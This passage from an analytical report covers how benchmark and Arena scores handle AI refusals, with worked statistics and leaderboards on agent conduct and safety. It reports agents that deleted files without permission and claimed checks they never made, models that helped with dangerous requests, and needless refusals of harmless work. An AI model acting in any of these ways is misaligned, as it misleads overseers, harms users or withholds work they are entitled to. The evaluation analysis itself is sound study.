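Another option is to compare the two versions only on prompts that both answered. In the example, each would win 55% on the easy prompts, and the false gain would disappear. But this can't detect damage to a skill that the new version no longer uses. If the model lost some medical knowledge while learning to refuse medical questions, nobody would find out until the developer relaxed the policy. The method also works badly for a whole leaderboard, because any prompt the most cautious model declines is excluded for every model.

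An evaluator can instead calculate bounds on the gap in answer quality. In the invented votes, the new version refused 80 prompts. If it had answered them and lost every vote, its win rate would have been 44.9%, or 36 rating points behind the old version. If it had won every vote, it would have been 20 points ahead. Apart from chance variation in the votes, the true gap lies within that range, which is too wide to be much use. Each extra refusal per hundred prompts widens it by about 7 points. Assuming that the new version would have won between 30% and 55% of those votes narrows the range to between 19 and 5 points behind, but the result then depends on that assumption being right.

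A model's score can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Anthropic's Fable 5 in two ways. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and in the other, a refusal counted as a failure. The choice hardly changed the score on Vals AI's overall index (75.14% and 74.92%), but on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

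If Fable 5 had answered every GPQA question, it would have scored at least 55.56%, the lower score. It could have exceeded the higher score, 93.18%, because that score includes Opus 4.8's answers. Those answers added 37.6 percentage points, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions.

A substitute model can also show whether the refused prompts were unusually hard. On Agents' Last Exam, another of the tests in that article, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those that its safeguards passed to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks went to Opus 4.8. On the whole exam, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%, so the diverted tasks were apparently no harder than the rest, at least for Opus 4.8. The 22.8% probably doesn't flatter Fable 5 much. (Fable 5 may have done part of the work on some diverted tasks, which would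 make them look easier.)

### Reweighting the votes

Scoring refusals separately from answers also lets a developer estimate how the new version would do with different users. It refused 8% of prompts in the invented votes, but a homework service might expect it to refuse only 1% of pupils' questions. If its answers and refusals won at the same rates as before, it would trail the old version there by about 11 points instead of 30.

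Its answers may also be better on some subjects than on others. To allow for that, an evaluator can give each vote a weight:

weight = (share of such votes in the target population)/(share of such votes in the data)

"Such votes" could mean all votes on medical prompts, or only those from people over 55. No mix is neutral, so someone has to choose the target and state it. A hospital and a games company would reasonably choose different targets.

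Large weights make the result much less certain. Suppose 2% of 10,000 votes concern medicine and a hospital wants medicine to count for 40%. Each of the 200 medical votes gets a weight of 20, and each of the others about 0.61. The effective number of votes is

(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights) ≈ 1,200

so the margin of error nearly triples. A hospital would do better to collect more medical votes.

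Outsiders can't weight Arena's released votes by voters' age or job because the data include neither. Weighting also can't help if a group never voted or never asked about a subject.

### What Arena measures besides votes

Arena has started to publish measures that don't depend on a choice between two answers. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that ranks models on factual accuracy as well as preference. Agent Arena, launched a month earlier, has no paired votes at all. A user gives an agent a job such as fixing a program, and the site picks the main model at random. Arena then scores the session on five signals:

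- **Confirmed success:** whether the user clicks to approve or disapprove of the result
- **Praise or complaint:** whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints
- **Steerability:** whether the user accepts the agent's attempt to fix a mistake
- **Bash recovery:** how many commands the agent needs to recover from a failed one
- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

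These definitions are from the launch; Arena published revised ones on 18 November. In one week before the launch, people set 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with a fixed mix of models, usually an equal one. It then averages the five results. Because the site assigns models at random, a cautious model doesn't end up with only the users who like caution.

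None of the five signals counts refusals. An agent that refused a harmless job would probably get disapproval and complaints, but it would pass the tool hallucination check because it would never call a missing tool. The steerability signal could also count against a model trained to resist pressure. If a user wrongly corrects the agent and it keeps its position, the user may reject its reply, and Arena would record a failure. Arena found that agents that push back usually only sound firm and rarely keep their position.

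The Alignment Index, which Arena added on 8 October, measures conduct more directly. Arena compared 27 models on failures across 90,000 agent sessions, including unauthorised actions, false attribution (crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source) and deceptive completion (claiming to have finished work the agent hasn't done). Some agents deleted files without permission, and others reported checks they had never made. OpenAI's models took several of the top places, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

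An arena voter could easily miss failures like these, and might even prefer an agent that falsely said it had checked its work. Publishing these failures as a separate index also avoids a weakness of the clinicians' safety-adjusted ranking, which combined safety and preference in a single number. But the failures Arena named don't include needless refusals, so an agent that declined every job would not be penalized for refusing, and it would never delete a file or falsely claim to have checked its work.

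Arena's agent safety leaderboard of 3 December has the same gap. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, according to 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), in a test environment with no internet connection. Other models judged whether the agent had helped.

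| | Runs in which it helped | Requests it helped with at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | about 15% | 28.8% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 68.3% |

The most cautious model, Inkling 2 Small, helped in 3.6% of runs. All 735 requests were ones a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would have come first.

The increase in the second column probably reflects chance, since the five runs seem to have been separate attempts and nobody argued with the models. The report instead interprets it as a sign that repeated asking wears a model down. When a model helped with a request at all, it did so in about half of the runs on average. This variation could help with the selection problem. If a model refuses a harmless prompt in some runs and answers it in others, evaluators can use the answers it gave to estimate the quality of those it withheld.

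The results also show that a simple mark for refusal doesn't suit agents. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after using a tool. If r were 1 in those cases, the rating model would treat an agent that had begun the task the same as one that had done nothing.

In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a safety index that counts needless refusals. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives the first share more weight. Artificial Analysis explains that without the second share, a model could get the highest score by refusing everything.

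Even so, a combined score can't show which kind of mistake a model makes. If refusing harmful requests counted for two-thirds of the score, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 65% of harmless ones would score 85%, and so would a model that refused 80% and answered 95%. The first would frustrate far more users. The index also covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, so it leaves out the refusals that policies disagree about. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' own services but runs open models without safety filters, so a difference between the two kinds may come from the filters rather than from training.

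### When only the safeguards change

When a developer changes the safeguards around a model already on Arena, comparing the votes before and after comes close to the thought experiment with the filtered copy. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a good candidate. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended it three days later, when the US government imposed export controls after researchers had found a way around its safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that helps screen its requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, but announced no change to the model itself.

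Arena's voters and the competing models may also have changed between June and July. An analyst could allow for that by calculating

(Fable 5 after − Fable 5 before) − (other models after − other models before)

where each term is a win rate against the same set of opponents. If the new classifier cost votes, the drop should appear on coding prompts and not on requests for poems.

The drop may be too small to measure. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the new classifier flagged five more prompts in every hundred, and Opus 4.8's answers to them earned, on average, a tenth of a vote less than Fable 5's would have, Fable 5 would lose only 3 or 4 points. That change would be too small to detect in the few days of votes from June.

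Even a clear result would show the effect of the classifier, not of safety training. It would also depend on what voters saw when the classifier flagged a prompt. The switch to Opus 4.8 is optional for testers, so Arena voters could see either a weaker model's answer or a refusal, and they would probably mind the refusal more.

Fable 5's biology safeguards offer a test in the opposite direction, because Anthropic began with a very broad classifier and then worked on making it more precise. If needless blocks had been losing Fable 5 votes, its win rate on biology questions should have risen once the classifier improved. Outsiders can't check either case, because Arena has released votes only through July 2025.

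*Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so a score that includes them may become outdated, but leaving them out means scoring a model the public can't use. Arena already lists some models separately by reasoning effort, such as Claude Opus 5 (High) and Claude Opus 5 (Max). It could also list each version of the safeguards separately, so that votes on one version don't count toward another's score.
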